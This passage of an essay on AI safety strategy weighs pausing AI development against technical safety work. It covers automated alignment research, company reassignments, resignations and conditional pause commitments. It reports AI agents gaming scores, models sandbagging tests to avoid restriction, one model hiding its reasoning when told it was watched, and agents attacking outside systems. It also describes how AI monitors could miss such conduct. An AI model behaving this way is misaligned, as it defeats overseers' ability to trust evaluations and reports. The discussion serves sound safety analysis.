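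The technical work might also make a pause less likely, perhaps because it reassures politicians. If the chance of a pause falls from 10% to 7% while the no-pause risk falls to 39%, the total risk is 36.97%, and almost all the gain is lost. If the chance of a pause falls even slightly further, the work increases the total risk. Other technical work can make a pause more likely. A convincing demonstration that a model deceives its developers might not directly make that model safer, but if it raised the chance of a pause by three percentage points, it would reduce the total risk as much as cutting the no-pause risk by one point without affecting the chance of a pause.

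The exchange rate between the two kinds of work is the chance of no pause divided by the difference between the two risks. In the first example this is 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3. It changes as follows with other inputs:

| Chance of a pause | Risk with a pause | Risk without | Total risk | Points of pause chance worth one point of no-pause risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 40% | 37% | 3.0 |
| 2% | 10% | 40% | 39.4% | 3.3 |
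| 30% | 10% | 40% | 31% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 30% | 40% | 39% | 9.0 |
| 10% | 5% | 20% | 18.5% | 6.0 |
| 10% | 7% | 75% | 68.2% | 1.3 |

The last row uses Greenblatt's risk estimates for Plans A and E. Comparing them exaggerates the effect of a pause, because Plan E includes almost no safety work as well as no delay.

If the estimated chance of a pause falls from 10% to 2%, the exchange rate rises only from 3.0 to 3.3. The rate depends far more on how much a pause would reduce the risk. If a pause would still leave the risk at 30%, perhaps because some developers would cheat, advocates would need to add nine points to the chance of a pause to match one point of technical progress.

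A researcher who says she does technical work because a pause is very unlikely also has to believe that people like her can do little to change its chances. A pause might have a 2% chance because it is almost impossible to bring about, or because so few people have tried. The first case favours technical work and the second favours working towards a pause, but she can't tell from the forecast alone which one she is in.

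The field can also do both. Suppose each kind of work has diminishing returns, so that four times as many people achieve only twice as much. Suppose also that equal numbers of people would move the chance of a pause and the risk without one by equal numbers of points. With the first row's figures, the best division of 100 people is 90 on technical work and 10 on advocacy. If advocates could move the chance of a pause by three times as many points, an even split would be best. Under either assumption, if 99 of the 100 were already doing technical work, the next recruit should be an advocate. She therefore needs to know how many people already do each kind of work, as well as which kind is better on average.

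### Using AI labour for safety

Plans C and D leave too little time for people to do most of the research themselves, so both rely on AI systems. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* set out the general case in March 2025. AI labour, meaning research and other work done by AI systems, can go towards safety, capabilities or something else. Carlsmith described two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable still. In the other, people use sufficiently safe AI to improve safety methods, which lets them safely use more capable AI. The second loop has to outpace the first or help to restrain it.

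Carlsmith thought that if only capabilities research benefited from AI labour, developers would probably soon have systems that nobody could control, unless there was a great deal of capability restraint. Even an equal supply of AI labour may not be enough. Suppose AI speeds up 90% of capabilities research tenfold, but only half of alignment research, because the other half depends on slow human judgement. Capabilities research then runs about 5.3 times as fast and alignment research about 1.8 times as fast. Even faster AI would barely help the alignment researchers. They would need to make more of their work suitable for AI, or slow capabilities research.

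Carlsmith considered automated alignment research the most important use of AI labour, but he listed many others. AI systems could secure the world's software against rogue AI, monitor for rogue systems and develop medical defences against biological weapons. They could forecast risks, where feedback is unusually clear because events show whether a forecast was right. They could also support capability restraint by finding and negotiating agreements that suit both sides, and by improving the devices that verify data centres' compliance with a treaty. A safety team with spare AI labour can therefore use some of it to help make a pause possible.

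Carlsmith pointed out that OpenAI's former superalignment team had aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it at great scale. He presented his own analysis of the idea at Anthropic in April 2025, several months before he joined the company. *Can we safely automate alignment research* links to his talk.

Some people object that you have to solve alignment before you can safely get much help from AI. Carlsmith quoted this objection from a 2024 text by Leahy and others. On this view, human researchers must make the decisive advances. As Carlsmith understood them, MIRI's leaders thought that even human researchers could not make them at their present level of ability. People would first have to enhance human intelligence, which would take a long time and probably need a sustained global pause.

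He thought anyone who wants to rely only on restraint or on human research should bear a heavy burden of proof, because sustained pauses are so hard to achieve. In his view, giving up on AI labour now would mean discarding the most powerful tool available, though also the most dangerous. At the time, he was fairly optimistic about automated alignment research, provided people tried hard at it. His later essay on joining Anthropic, where the plan is to get lucky or get help from AI, was more pessimistic. Both essays support doing the work, but the later one gives a researcher much less reason to expect it to be enough.

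### When to spend the time

This strategy works best in what Carlsmith called the "sweet spot", when AI systems would be capable enough to improve safety radically but people's precautions would still leave them no way to disempower humanity. A developer that can delay only for a limited time might do best to save the delay for this period. If a company uses a six-month lead when AI makes safety research five times faster, it gets thirty months' worth of work, compared with six if it uses the lead today without such help.

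That is an argument against pausing early, and Carlsmith saw its weaknesses. An early pause might make a later one easier, because governments and companies would have practised working together and set up ways to check on each other. A developer that races towards the danger while promising to stop at the last moment also gives others reason to doubt that it will stop. The sweet spot may be too brief to use, or may not exist if AI becomes able to overpower people before it can help them much. Developers may also have trouble telling when they have reached it.

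A developer that continues development will eventually leave the sweet spot and have AI systems that could take over. It must then rely on the systems' motives as well as its own precautions. A reader commented on the essay that humanity's survival depends on how every developer behaves, not just one. AI labour that makes the most careful company safer does little to reduce the risk from the others unless they also adopt its methods, which is a particular problem for Plan C.

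### An experiment with automated researchers

The most direct evidence that AI can do some alignment research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study by people at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of California, Berkeley. The team chose ten known failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth). For each failure, they picked a small publicly available model and three to five benchmarks (standard tests), then set AI agents to find a way of training the model to behave better.

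The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's models. A first group surveyed the research literature, and then five agents worked in parallel on the same failure for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper on it, and trained the small model for about half an hour on a single processor. A separate program scored the result and posted it to a forum where all five could read and build on it. The agents never saw the test questions, and the rules forbade them to copy answers from a stronger model.

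The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed. Training that raised a model from 60% to 80%, for example, closed half the gap. The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of this score across the benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

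Scores rose on all ten failures, and the top method for each also improved results on another benchmark that no agent had worked on. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate test that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the chosen methods beat the untrained model on almost every failure. The improvements were still far from complete. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed about 23% and 29% of the gap.

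Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience of technical AI safety to propose methods. They had up to eight hours each and supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent's use of Claude cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, excluding processors, while a person's full eight hours would cost $1,200.

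The comparison heavily favours the agents. They could test an idea, see its score and try again, whereas the people submitted an idea once and could not revise it. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues did not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

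A second test is more informative about how to divide the labour. The researchers started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well. But all the agents had read the same human literature, and on sycophancy 98% of their methods followed one existing line of work. The result suggests that, for a familiar problem, one more researcher's initial idea adds little to what the field has already published, but it is much weaker evidence about problems on which the field has published nothing useful.

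Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to what a frontier company would need. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data that would fix all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and scored 65% on the simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some training of this kind, and the score covers only the ten failures, so the experiment doesn't show that a weaker model can replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

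### Work that people struggle to check

The experiment used only problems with a score, which avoided the hardest part of alignment research. A researcher can tell whether a model has stopped agreeing with false claims on a test, but it's harder to tell whether an argument that superintelligence will be safe is correct, or whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes the test. Carlsmith listed this difficulty among three basic objections to using AI for safety, since people who can't judge safety work may be unable to get good work out of AI. The other two are that misaligned systems may deliberately do worse on safety research than on other tasks, because successful safety research would thwart them, and that systems powerful enough to help may already be powerful enough to take over.

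*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems could fail badly at alignment research even if they don't sabotage it. According to the paper, many important tasks in the field have no clear standard of success, so the systems may make systematic errors that neither they nor the people overseeing them notice. Developers would then be confident that they had aligned the next system when they had not.

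A convincing but mistaken safety case would be worse than finding no solution, because the company would go ahead, whereas a company that knows it has failed can hold back or ask for a pause. Assigning more AI agents to the research may not help. Suppose five agents each have a 10% chance of reaching the wrong conclusion. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If they all make the same mistake because they share a training process, the chance is still one in ten, and their agreement makes the mistake look better supported.

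Cheating is a related problem, though Chen and colleagues detected it in only 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) in the Anthropic experiment. None of those attempts became a method they reported. But the monitor was also an AI system, and the final review used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. The 2.4% excludes any cheating that the review missed. The researchers noted that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, but that agents more focused on their scores might.

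Checking all 1,601 methods by hand would defeat the purpose of using AI agents. At one hour per method, it would take one person forty 40-hour weeks. Chen and colleagues had the agents write a paper before each experiment, partly so that people could understand a method without running it again and the agents could not change their account after seeing the result. Another AI system compared each paper with the code. This saves people a lot of time, but they still have to trust that AI system.

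They proposed that people choose or build the tests, AI agents search for methods that score well on them, and people refine the best ones. This seems right for the ten failures they studied. It also means that human researchers should spend more of their time on problems that don't yet have a test, such as failures that have never appeared in a model. Chen and colleagues warned that some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive. Alignment research could then fall behind capabilities research even while the agents kept succeeding at every task that could be scored quickly.

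A researcher who follows this division may still help the race. Carlsmith acknowledged that talk of using AI for safety could give companies cover for dangerous development and draw effort away from restraint. In terms of the earlier example, a project that takes one point off the no-pause risk must not take three points off the chance of a pause. Success on a familiar benchmark is the result most likely to reduce that chance, because a company can easily present it as evidence that alignment is under control.

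### What the companies have reassigned

Frontier companies have recently moved some people from making models more capable to making them safer. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had already transferred dozens of technical employees, mainly from its pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and inference (running finished models) teams. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

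Such a transfer adds a person to safety and takes one away from capabilities, so it can help more than hiring an outsider who was already doing safety research elsewhere. But Anthropic did not say how many of the staff would study alignment. Some could work on security, which can prevent thieves from copying a model without making the model behave better. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems, which suggests that security work could occupy many people.

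The size of the change is also uncertain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them, but he gave no number. If 150 people transferred, they would be 5% of a company of 3,000, or 15% of a technical workforce of 1,000.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. A fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. It takes up 8% of the time between models if they arrive every 26 weeks, and a third if they arrive every six. If the rule covers alignment research, it also delays when safety teams can use the new model, but two weeks spent checking whether that model can be trusted would probably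 be worth the delay.

OpenAI has given more detail about monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the company's response to the break-in by its agents and to early signs that its coming model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that software inspects a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, and passes anything worrying to automated investigators. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

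Here AI does nearly all the monitoring and people make the final decision. OpenAI expects its models to soon do most of its security work as well, including defending against other models. This makes sense given the volume of activity, but it relies on the AI investigators to recognize what is serious enough to show a person.

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used for the inference it covers. This doesn't mean that 20% of all the company's computing goes to safety. If the monitored work took up 30% of OpenAI's computing, monitoring would add 6% to the total. Help Net Security reported that the company was moving safety and alignment projects into its new secure environments first, while many other projects stayed paused. While that lasted, safety work had a priority that the 20% figure doesn't measure.

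Staff numbers will become a worse guide to a company's safety effort as AI does more of the research. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and moves 150 of them to safety, while its AI systems do as much work as another 2,000 researchers and spend 5% of their effort on safety. The company could truthfully say that 15% of its researchers work on safety, but only about 8% of its total research effort would go to safety. Outsiders would need to see how a company divides its AI labour to know whether it is following anything like Plan C, and neither Anthropic's transfers nor OpenAI's monitoring costs show that.

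## The case for stopping and saying so

Greenblatt's Plans C and D, like Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic, are based on the expectation that the race will continue. Some people who see the danger similarly think this is the wrong starting point. They argue that if you believe a project may kill everyone, you should stop helping it, say publicly why, and urge your colleagues to stop too.

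Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, called stopping the obvious thing to do and wrote that anyone who carries on needs a very good reason. A merely plausible reason isn't enough, because almost everyone in a race has one. Staff at OpenAI can say that Google would build superintelligence anyway, and staff at Google can say the same about OpenAI. If a thousand people at each company stay for this reason, all two thousand are sustaining a race they would prefer to stop.

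Staying also affects what outsiders believe. Few politicians can judge the technical arguments, so they watch what the experts do. When people warn that AI may kill everyone and then go back to building it, a politician may reasonably conclude that they don't mean it. One advocate of a halt reported in 2025 that several elected officials had noticed that the companies talk about risk but don't ask anyone to shut them down. A researcher who resigns and explains why is easier to believe, because she gives up her salary and listeners have less reason to suspect that her warning is advertising.

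The best-known statement of the underlying fear is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They argued that because developers train modern AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, nobody can choose precisely what a system will end up wanting. A superintelligence with the wrong goals, they said, would have little reason to keep people alive and could get rid of them. They concluded that if anyone built superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone would die, and they called for an international ban.

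If they are right, winning the race is worth almost nothing. In the earlier version of Carlsmith's stag hunt, joining a race against a rushing rival raised your expected result from 0.20 to 0.35. If the extinction risk is instead 95% whoever wins, and the other figures stay the same, joining raises it only from 0.025 to about 0.038. The argument that a careful company should be in front then loses nearly all its force.

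Most people in AI safety are much less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares. People can argue for quitting without being that certain, but the argument is harder to make when the risk is lower, because it then matters more who builds superintelligence. If a careful developer could cut a 30% risk to 20%, its presence in the race might do a lot of good.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, then 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on X on 7 September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that "neither company is acting responsibly".

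He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake for civilization. Anthropic's staff had, in his view, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible. His criticism of Anthropic is close to Zarkesh's, and it is more awkward than his criticism of OpenAI for people who defend working inside the race.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, supported much of this in a personal capacity but, like Hubinger, did not resign. He wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and that researchers still had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He thinks companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

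Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving when he did. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had been there for four months and that employees must stay for six before they own any equity. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety had usually worked for years and had presumably kept their shares. Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, and Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* in November that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity. The sacrifice is good evidence that Coxon is sincere, but it has no bearing on whether he is right, and four months is a short time to judge a company.

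According to Axios, he conceded that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. But he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip oversight steps. He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pressing ahead. He also worried that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, which makes test results harder to trust.

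His case against Anthropic is therefore mostly a forecast of how its incentives will affect its behavior. A forecast can still be a good reason to leave, because an employee who waits for proof that her company has compromised on safety may get it too late to do anything. But if she leaves because of a forecast, she won't be there to object when the company does compromise.

Nolan described Coxon as calling on other employees to follow his lead, but the passage she quoted is milder. In it, Coxon asks researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". A researcher could call for different conditions without resigning.

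### What critics ask of researchers

Some people who want researchers to stop helping the race ask them to leave capabilities work. Others want safety researchers to leave the companies as well, and still others would let safety researchers stay if they publicly call for a halt.

Mowshowitz objects most strongly to people taking capabilities jobs to advance their careers or gain influence, because they would be directly building what they fear. He has advised people that a safety role at a frontier company can be reasonable if the company does genuine safety work and the role won't turn into capabilities research. The demand that people refuse capabilities jobs is the easiest to defend because, by Carlsmith's reckoning, a capabilities researcher has no separate safety work to weigh against any harm her company does.

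Some people agree with nearly all of the argument for stopping but keep working. An Anthropic employee doing capabilities work wrote in 2025 that a competent civilization would not permit the current course. The employee was about 70% confident that a global moratorium lasting a few decades would be a substantial improvement, and thought a controlled slowdown by a factor of five to ten would probably be better still. But the employee also thought the capabilities work was probably good on balance because it gave Anthropic more influence. The employee would probably have quit if large numbers of people at other companies had felt the same way, but there was little sign that they did.

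Some people argue that safety researchers should leave too, because companies can benefit from their presence. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* warns of "align-washing", in which a company uses its alignment work to look conscientious. This may help it avoid stricter safety rules and attract more talented, idealistic engineers, some of whom will then help build more powerful models. *Do you work at an AI lab?* more bluntly urges staff in general to quit, and mocks the idea that the companies are altruistically building a world without disease or suffering. One reader objected that it claimed to know what people secretly believed, much as a preacher might tell an atheist that he already knows God exists. Such claims are often false, and they are unlikely to persuade anyone who has thought hard about staying.

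A walkout by alignment researchers also might not take away a company's good image. Much ordinary training aims to make models do what users want, for instance by stopping them from flattering people or gaming their scores. Most of the staff who do this training don't think much about superintelligence and would not leave. A company could present their work to politicians as alignment research, and few politicians could tell the difference. The company would lose the people most likely to notice a serious problem but keep most of its good image.

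Researchers who call for a halt while staying in their jobs avoid that loss. In 2025 a public appeal asked safety researchers at the companies to say openly if they thought the race should stop. A researcher at Google DeepMind declined. He did not think a ban was remotely likely or that governments would carry it out well, and he did not think alignment was so hard that every plan within the current approach was doomed. He thought a statement would achieve nothing if the public ignored it, and might annoy colleagues and reduce his influence over how the company handled safety if they noticed it. He thought people who wanted to change a company's culture would do better to circulate memos and argue in its internal channels, but this was not among his own top priorities.

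The two sides disagreed about how many people it would take. The DeepMind researcher said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, would call for everyone to be shut down. He thought that even if half of all the companies' safety staff did so, the public would still see experts who disagreed. An advocate of the appeal replied that 12 respected people at one company would be enough to make the view easier to voice there, and that the company's leaders might eventually be able to voice it too. The advocate suggested a modest version: researchers giving interviews about their technical work could mention in passing that they wish the whole world would stop. The advocate said that if a company responded by taking away their permission to speak, they should resign and give that as the reason.

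In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz thought *Pacing the Frontier* owed much of its success to careful wording. The organisers avoided the word "pause" and did not spell out the threat of extinction, so people could sign without agreeing on how bad things were. That success therefore doesn't show how many would sign a call for an immediate halt, and the number could still be under 50.

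*Plan 1 and Plan 2* suggests a social reason for this reluctance. Plan 1 is to stop the race, and Plan 2 is to prepare for superintelligence in case the race continues. Many people working on Plan 2 sincerely want to help humanity. Others were drawn by status and have persuaded themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they will do it most safely. The two groups share offices and friends, so the sincere ones gradually become less willing to do even small things for Plan 1, such as signing a public statement. This is plausible but hard to test, and the DeepMind researcher's reply shows that someone can also refuse for substantive reasons.

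### Alexander's argument against SURA

In the autumn of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA* on LessWrong, a forum many AI safety researchers use. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is his critical label for the view that stopping is the only ethical course, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway", as Mowshowitz quoted him. Its supporters want companies that take misalignment seriously to stop even if their rivals don't. They want worried employees to quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, even if they think their company is better than its competitors. They also want any country that understands the danger to ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if others, such as China, keep going.

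Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. His Plan C covers everything that might happen without one, so it is much broader than Greenblatt's plan of the same name. He thinks Plan A is the best option but probably won't happen, so a large share of the futures in which humanity survives will come through Plan C. He therefore wants people to support Plan A while preparing as well as they can for Plan C. In his view, SURA weakens Plan C to make Plan A more likely, because a good outcome under Plan C depends on companies whose leaders and staff take alignment seriously, and SURA tells those people to leave.

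Mowshowitz accepted more of this than his title suggests. He agreed that Plan A probably won't happen, given how much is uncertain, and called this Alexander's strongest point. He also agreed that SURA would damage Plan C if everyone concerned followed it to the letter. But he thought the decisions people were making were much smaller, such as whether one more researcher should quit, and that their effects were far less obvious. He expected reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C. For instance, a government that has heard the warnings might demand better security and testing even if it never agrees to a pause.

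The dispute turns partly on how likely alignment is to succeed during a race. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a coordinated pause and a 10% risk of catastrophe if one happens. Suppose also that a campaign of unilateral stopping would add two percentage points to the risk without a pause. These figures are invented. To break even, the campaign would have to raise the chance of a pause as follows:

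| Risk without a pause | Total risk before the campaign | Chance of a pause needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14.5% | 36% |
| 40% | 37% | 16% |
| 90% | 82% | 12% |

Someone who thinks that alignment will probably work out even in a race should be very reluctant to damage the fallback. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that it is nearly hopeless would accept the same damage to raise the chance of a pause by about two percentage points. Mowshowitz respected that pessimism but was not fully convinced by it. If he is right that sensible forms of stopping don't harm the fallback, even a tiny increase in the chance of a pause would be worth having.

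### What the others would do

Alexander's argument also depends on who would be left. Suppose that 30% of a company's staff worry seriously about misalignment and half of them quit. If nobody replaces them, the worried share falls to about 18%. The company becomes less cautious even though nobody has changed their mind. New recruits would probably make this worse, since publicity about the resignations would put off applicants who shared the leavers' concerns.

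The same reasoning applies to whole companies, except that a company's exit could also slow its rivals. Suppose a careful company has a 40% chance of building superintelligence first, with a 35% risk of catastrophe if it does and a 45% risk if a rival does. The overall risk is 41%. If the careful company drops out and its rivals carry on as before, the risk rises to 45%. But the rivals would have one fewer competitor to chase and fewer ideas to copy, so they might move more slowly. If the extra time lowered their risk below 41%, dropping out would be safer. Mowshowitz thinks that advancing capabilities uses up valuable time, and anyone who wants Anthropic to stay in the race needs to believe that it uses up only a little.

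There is little evidence that rivals would slow down voluntarily. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, points out that each week a company holds back gives its competitors a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026. It then released its Astra model even though, according to 80,000 Hours, outside testers had told the company that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe.

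Alexander's critics objected that a company could stop without permanently giving up its place. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that Alexander had attacked a version of the idea that few sensible people would defend, and that Alexander admitted this deep in his own post. Irving proposed that a frontier company halt its training runs, and perhaps all its capabilities research, and invite others to follow. It would move the affected staff to alignment and product improvement, and resume training if nobody followed. A company three months ahead that tried this for six weeks would lose half its lead, a real but limited loss. This unilateral pause includes a plan for what to do if the race continues, so it falls outside Alexander's definition of SURA.

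Irving also disputed the idea that it must be easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do than to pause on its own. To keep such a promise, managers would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals had really stopped, and companies rarely make expensive decisions on that basis. A company that simply stops can define the pause to suit its own teams. His plan still has some of the same problem, because the company must judge whether others have followed before it resumes, and managers with customers waiting will be tempted to decide quickly that they haven't.

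### Whether raising the alarm helps

Alexander went further and argued that SURA hurt even Plan A's chances. Mowshowitz thought it was obvious that people help when they quit the major companies and raise the alarm. Coxon's resignation is the best evidence for this view. His post had more than 115 million views within days, and soon afterward prominent politicians called for regulation and Amodei called for a slower pace.

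The next resignation can't be counted on to have the same effect as Coxon's. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* lists several people who had left earlier with similar warnings, including Geoffrey Hinton (Google, 2023), Daniel Kokotajlo (OpenAI, 2024) and Mrinank Sharma (Anthropic, earlier in 2026). None of them drew the same public response. Noahpinion could not say why Coxon had, but noted that AI had just solved a famous problem in mathematics and that OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face. If the timing made the difference, Coxon's success is weak evidence of what a resignation would achieve in a quieter month.

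The earlier resignations may also have made it easier for others to speak out later. In *AI #189*, Mowshowitz described the weeks after Coxon's post as a "preference cascade", in which people begin to state a view they already held once they see others doing so. If that is right, the people who spoke earlier helped make the cascade possible, even though the person who set it off got the attention. Each resignation would then be worth more than its own publicity suggests, though nobody could say in advance how much more.

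Some people are also wary of stirring up the public, because a frightened government might ban too much or pass the wrong rules. Katja Grace, who had made the case for slowing down in 2022, rejected this worry in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She argued that regulating AI too heavily would do tiny harm compared with regulating it too lightly, and that badly designed rules will often just slow things down, which she would welcome. She also saw little risk that people would stop AI and then fail to restart it for a very long time, since they would hardly forget such a useful technology.

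Her argument is strong against people who share her estimate of the danger and worry only about overshooting. It doesn't fully answer Alexander, whose main concern is that people will use up their influence inside the companies on a campaign that fails. Public awareness and insider influence can grow together, as they seem to have done in September, but they conflict when an insider has to resign to be heard.

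### The good guys' race

On 28 November, Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) summarised how Plan C would look from outside. In his summary, the companies that take alignment seriously race to widen their lead over the others. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves and focus fully on making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before a less careful company catches up.

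Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and has long admired Alexander, thought this was much the same as an openly nationalist plan to win, because in both cases people decide that they are the good guys and should therefore get powerful AI first. He argued against Alexander using one of Alexander's own old essays, which recommended weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical argument, over weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Racing is clearly the second kind, because a reckless company that sincerely believes in its own virtue can use the same argument to speed up. Buterin thought that in most human conflicts each side has good reason to think it is right, so a rule that the righteous should win will usually lead to a fight.

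Alexander replied on X, and Pace (2026) quoted part of his answer in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. He repeated that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the most careful companies. He accepted that the second might fail, but argued that if you try your hardest to reach an agreement and can't, that doesn't mean the better side should surrender. He would not ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

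Ben Pace offered different comparisons. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a second militia arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. A government that managed to stop the cartels would be unlikely to reward the second militia. In another, a country learns that one neighbour is secretly building enough nuclear weapons to threaten everyone with extinction, and that another neighbour is racing to do the same to stop the first. Pace thought the country should punish both.

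These analogies differ in whether an outside authority can stop both sides. No government can make both armies in Ukraine stop fighting, but the government in Pace's Mexico can arrest both militias. AI companies are more like the militias if governments are able and willing to restrain all of them, and more like countries at war if they aren't. Alexander and Pace therefore disagree mainly about whether an outside authority can stop the race, and their analogies can't settle that because each assumes an answer.

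In Pace's last example, which involves no government, a company is turning from safety work to building a doomsday device because it considers its people more upstanding than its competitor's. An employee must decide whether to stay or to quit and condemn both companies. Alexander would want her to consider how her leaving would affect the fallback. If she is one capabilities engineer among thousands, it would probably have very little effect, so his argument gives her much less reason to stay in her job than it gives her company to stay in the race.

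## Promises to pause under stated conditions

A company can take a middle position between staying in the race and leaving it: it keeps developing AI but promises in advance to stop if a model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready. It carries on until a test gives it a reason to stop, which may never happen, whereas in Irving's plan the company stops first and waits to see who follows. A researcher who wants a pause can support a conditional promise without persuading anyone that the danger is near. Colleagues who think dangerous AI is decades away can support it too, since they don't expect it to interrupt their work for a long time.

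### From threshold to halt

Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and if necessary it delays release or development until it does. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023, privately encouraged companies to adopt it, and explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In his main example, X is the ability to guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon, and Y is protection that stops ordinary users from easily getting that help. By 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed policies along these lines. Anthropic called its version a responsible scaling policy, and many people now use that name for all of them.

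A company that has chosen a threshold needs a test for whether a model has crossed it. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run. For the weapons example, an amateur would try to complete a harmless task of equal difficulty with the model's help. Such tests are slow and expensive, so companies would mostly use quicker, cheaper ones, designed so that a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the limit eval too.

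The company also needs to start building safeguards well before its models become dangerous. If a dangerous model would score 100, scores double every four months, and the safeguards take eight months to build, the company has to start when its models score 25. If it tests only every four months, it may notice a crossing almost four months late, so it has to set its alarm at 12.5. A company that sets its alarm at 50 will have to halt or break its promise. Google's policy has an early-warning threshold of this sort. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had already passed it for help with cyberattacks.

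These promises assume that the tests work. Rodriguez (2026) explained in an 80,000 Hours episode that models have deliberately done badly on tests after working out that a high score would keep them from release. OpenAI's Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that this was being read. Rodriguez added that a checkpoint usually comes after the model has been built, so a model that fails could still be stolen or might try to escape.

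A promise to stop also needs to define "stop." Withholding a model from customers protects the public from customers' misuse, but it doesn't prevent the model from misbehaving on the company's own computers, where it may be helping to build its successor. To address that risk, the company has to stop training the model or using it internally, which is a much greater sacrifice.

Finally, someone must be able to change the rule, since the first version will contain mistakes. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared these policies to an early release of a product, which a company tries out and improves. He thought research alone could easily take decades to produce mature risk management. He advised critics to worry less about a lack of rigour and more about how often companies revised their policies and whether they resolved the questions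 they had listed as open.

This is sensible advice for a new field, but a company may revise a threshold either because it has learned that the threshold was in the wrong place or because the threshold has become inconvenient. It will give a safety reason either way. If the company alone decides, outsiders can do little except judge that reason. Newman and colleagues argued that government, universities and civil society should help to set and oversee the thresholds, because the risks fall on everyone.

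### The case for conditional promises in 2023

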